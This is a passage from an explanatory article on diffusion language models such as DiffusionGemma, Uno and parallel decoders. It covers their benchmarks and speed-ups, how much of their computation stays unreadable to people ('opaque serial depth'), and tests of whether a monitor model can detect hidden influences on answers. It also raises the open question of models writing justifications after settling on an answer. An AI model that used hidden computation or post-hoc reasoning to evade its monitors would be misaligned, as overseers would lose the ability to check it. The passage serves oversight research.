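**Correcting an answer from later text.** DiffusionGemma had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the working. At step 4 its best guess was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the square roots of 400 and 800 below the answer, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. The correct answer is 8, the squares of 21 to 28. Since 9 would be right if 400 counted, the working may have corrected the handling of 400 more than the arithmetic.

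The model doesn't always correct itself. In some runs it committed to an answer before its reasoning had settled and couldn't change it afterwards. This was common when the right answer had a different number of tokens, because correcting it would have meant moving all the text after it. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct itself only while it is still unsure of the answer. The training noise may contribute, since a random word is much easier to recognise as wrong than a plausible but incorrect number.

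For a Python function that finds a certain stretch of a list, the model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code block, then the main loop, and only then the tracking variables and comments above the loop. The same pattern recurred across many programming prompts, so the order of lines in a finished program is a poor guide to the order in which the model wrote them.

The model sometimes predicts a word before it determines the word's position, an effect called **token smearing**. While describing a function that checks for balanced brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at several neighbouring positions and only later settled on the final ones. Line breaks and commas often smear in this way. Engels and colleagues saw no smearing when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before, because it couldn't predict far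 enough ahead.

**Sequence smearing.** At step 3 of the problem about square numbers, the model's predictions were split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit candidate. A second digit would push the rest of the text one position to the right, so the predictions for the following positions were a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the same sentence. One step later, the two-digit version had almost vanished. Engels and colleagues compare this with a search that keeps several candidates at once, but they found it only for spacing and have no convincing case of the model mixing two sentences with different meanings.

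**Intermediate-context reasoning.** In this task, the finished text leaves out a value that the model needs to work out later terms. DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, like the Fibonacci numbers, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. For example, 8, 13, 21 would become 8, 1Gold, 21, and working out the 21 requires the 13. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to get the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once they were stable. In other runs the 3 stayed, perhaps because the model had locked it in.

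Engels and colleagues give examples of these patterns but don't report how often they occur. They list as an open question how often DiffusionGemma settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Yeom and colleagues counted answer-first trajectories in LLaDA and Dream, but nobody has yet published a similar count for DiffusionGemma.

### How much of the computation can people read?

An autoregressive model has to turn its work into a readable token after every pass. DiffusionGemma passes vectors from step to step, and could in principle use them for a long calculation that never appears as text. Engels and colleagues measure this possibility with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in a model where each operation needs the result of the one before and no state along the way is readable by people.

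For Gemma 4 26B A4B, they compute an upper bound of 21,235 operations. For DiffusionGemma it depends on how one classes the states between denoising steps:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The chain runs through all 48 steps if the states are unreadable, but starts again at each step if they are readable. The figure of 28.6 is a worst case, because a typical canvas takes only about a third as many steps. It also measures only how much hidden computation the design permits, and a model may use very little of that.

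Engels and colleagues tested whether the states are readable by removing most of the information from the vectors. One version kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and another kept only the tokens with a probability above 0.03. In both, they spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so that it carried no information. The model scored as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A short list of tokens per position is therefore enough for the model, at least on average over those tests.

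A list of words can still encode something other than what the words mean, so they also checked which words appeared, using 800 real user prompts. With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the first steps, matched or were similar in meaning to a word that ended up at that position or within ten places of it. The model seems to use its vectors mostly for guesses about the final text. The criterion is generous, since a token counts if it resembles any of 21 words, and it still leaves some tokens unexplained. With the eight-token version, many more were unexplained, mainly because late in a run the model is sure of one token and the other seven are close to noise.

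The "Gold" example shows a limit to this. Each intermediate state is readable, but someone who has only the final text would never see the 3. Saving the intermediate predictions would solve that problem, but a person or another model would then have a much longer record to check.

Engels and colleagues then tested monitorability, or how well a second model, the monitor, can tell from a response what influenced it. In some tests, they added a hint to a question and checked whether the monitor could tell that the hint had changed the answer. In others, every solution required a certain theorem, and the monitor had to find signs of it in the reasoning. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable.

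Three things weaken this result as evidence about diffusion. The responses ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma reasons from left to right between canvases, like any other model. Monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower, and nobody has tested it. DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test, which probably put it at a disadvantage because longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The comparison also covers only six of the twelve datasets. It omits five because at least one of the models reacted too little to the change in the prompt, and a sixth, which tests for lying about a failed task, because DiffusionGemma never lied.

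### Parallel speed with left-to-right quality

DiffusionGemma gave up accuracy because the conversion changed Gemma 4's weights and its way of generating text. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, leave the autoregressive model as it is. Their model, Uno, adds a small set of diffusion weights to every layer, and uses them only to draft text that the original weights then check:

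1. Append a short block of random tokens to the text so far. In one pass, the original weights choose the first new token, and the original and added weights together draft the others.
2. In a second pass, use the original weights alone to compute the probability p of each drafted token, given all the tokens before it.
3. Go through the draft from left to right, and keep each token with probability min(1, p/q), where q is the probability that the draft gave it.
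4. At the first rejection, discard the rest of the block and draw a replacement from the probability that the draft had left uncovered.

Suppose the original model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each, but the draft gives them 80% and 20%. The rule keeps a drafted "New" 62.5% of the time, which lowers its share to 50%, and otherwise replaces it with "Los", which raises the share of "Los" to 50%. The output has exactly the distribution the original model would have produced one token at a time. This method is called speculative decoding, and it usually needs a separate, smaller model to write the drafts.

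Uno needs two passes per block, so with blocks of four it generates only about 1.8 tokens per pass, a tenth of DiffusionGemma's rate. It is 2.2 times as fast as its base model for a single request and 1.5 times as fast for 64 simultaneous requests. A summary in the paper gives a speedup of more than double at every batch size, which the 1.5 figure contradicts. DiffusionGemma is faster for one user, but Uno produces more text in total when a chip serves as many requests as it can hold.

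Sahoo and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with DiffusionGemma and with scores for Mercury 2 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

| Benchmark | Uno | Mercury 2 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 39.6 | 27 | 14.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 68.4 | not reported | 18.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 68.0 | 36 | 19.7 |
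| AIME 2026 | 86.3 | not reported | 70.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77.1 | 77 | 70.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 14.3 | 20 | 17.7 |

Uno wins by a wide margin on long software or document tasks. It loses to both rivals on factual knowledge, although Sahoo and colleagues write that it beats the open diffusion models on every benchmark. The comparison is weak evidence about diffusion itself, because Uno's scores are those of its autoregressive base, which they trained on about 23 trillion tokens of their own data. A fairer test of the method would add the same kind of diffusion weights to Gemma 4 and compare the result with DiffusionGemma.

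They also put Uno's total output at about 4.6 times Mercury 2's, but that figure compares the two under different loads, with Uno at its largest batch and Mercury 2 at ten requests. The newer *K2-Horizon* (2026), released in November, includes a 7-billion-parameter model with Uno's added weights. It reports the same speed-ups of 2.2 and 1.5 times, and again higher scores than DiffusionGemma.

Uno also lacks DiffusionGemma's ability to use later text to correct an earlier answer, because the original weights accept only an unbroken run of tokens from the left. With an answer-first prompt, Uno would therefore perform the same as its base model.

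*Parallel Language Models* attack the problem from the other end, by making tokens from the same pass agree with one another. In the New York example, a one-step decoder goes wrong because it tosses a separate coin for each word. Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, toss the coins first and show them to the network. Each position i receives a random input uᵢ, and the token there is

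xᵢ = f(text so far, u₁, …, uᵢ).

If u₁ determines whether the first word is "New" or "Los", the network can also use u₁ at the second position to pick the matching "York" or "Angeles". One pass is then enough, provided the network has learned what each random input implies for the words after it.

To teach it this, Draxler and colleagues train one set of weights in two modes. The left-to-right mode computes next-token probabilities and assigns each possible token a matching share of the random inputs, so a token with a probability of 50% gets half of them. The parallel mode then learns to recover the original tokens in blocks of 16 from the block's random inputs and the text before it. During generation, the left-to-right mode checks each block because the later tokens in a block are less reliable.

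They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter autoregressive model and three parallel versions in the same way. On GSM8K, the parallel versions scored between 29.4% and 32.6%, compared with 27.9% for the autoregressive model, and answered more than five times as many questions per second. On HumanEval, two of the three scored higher and one lower. On an instruction-following test, all three scored slightly lower, at 2.3 to 2.5 times the speed. A model also answers more questions per second when its responses are shorter, so these figures may overstate the gain per token. The fast setting accepts any token to which the left-to-right mode gives a reasonably high probability, so unlike Uno, it doesn't reproduce the left-to-right distribution exactly. The models' scores are low, so they don't show whether the method works for models that can reason well.

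*Line-Coupled Language Model* (2026) keeps left-to-right order only within each line. At every step, the model adds one token to each of several lines, based on all the text it has generated so far across them. It can therefore start a later line before finishing an earlier one, so it can write a conclusion and the reasons for it at the same time, even without diffusion.
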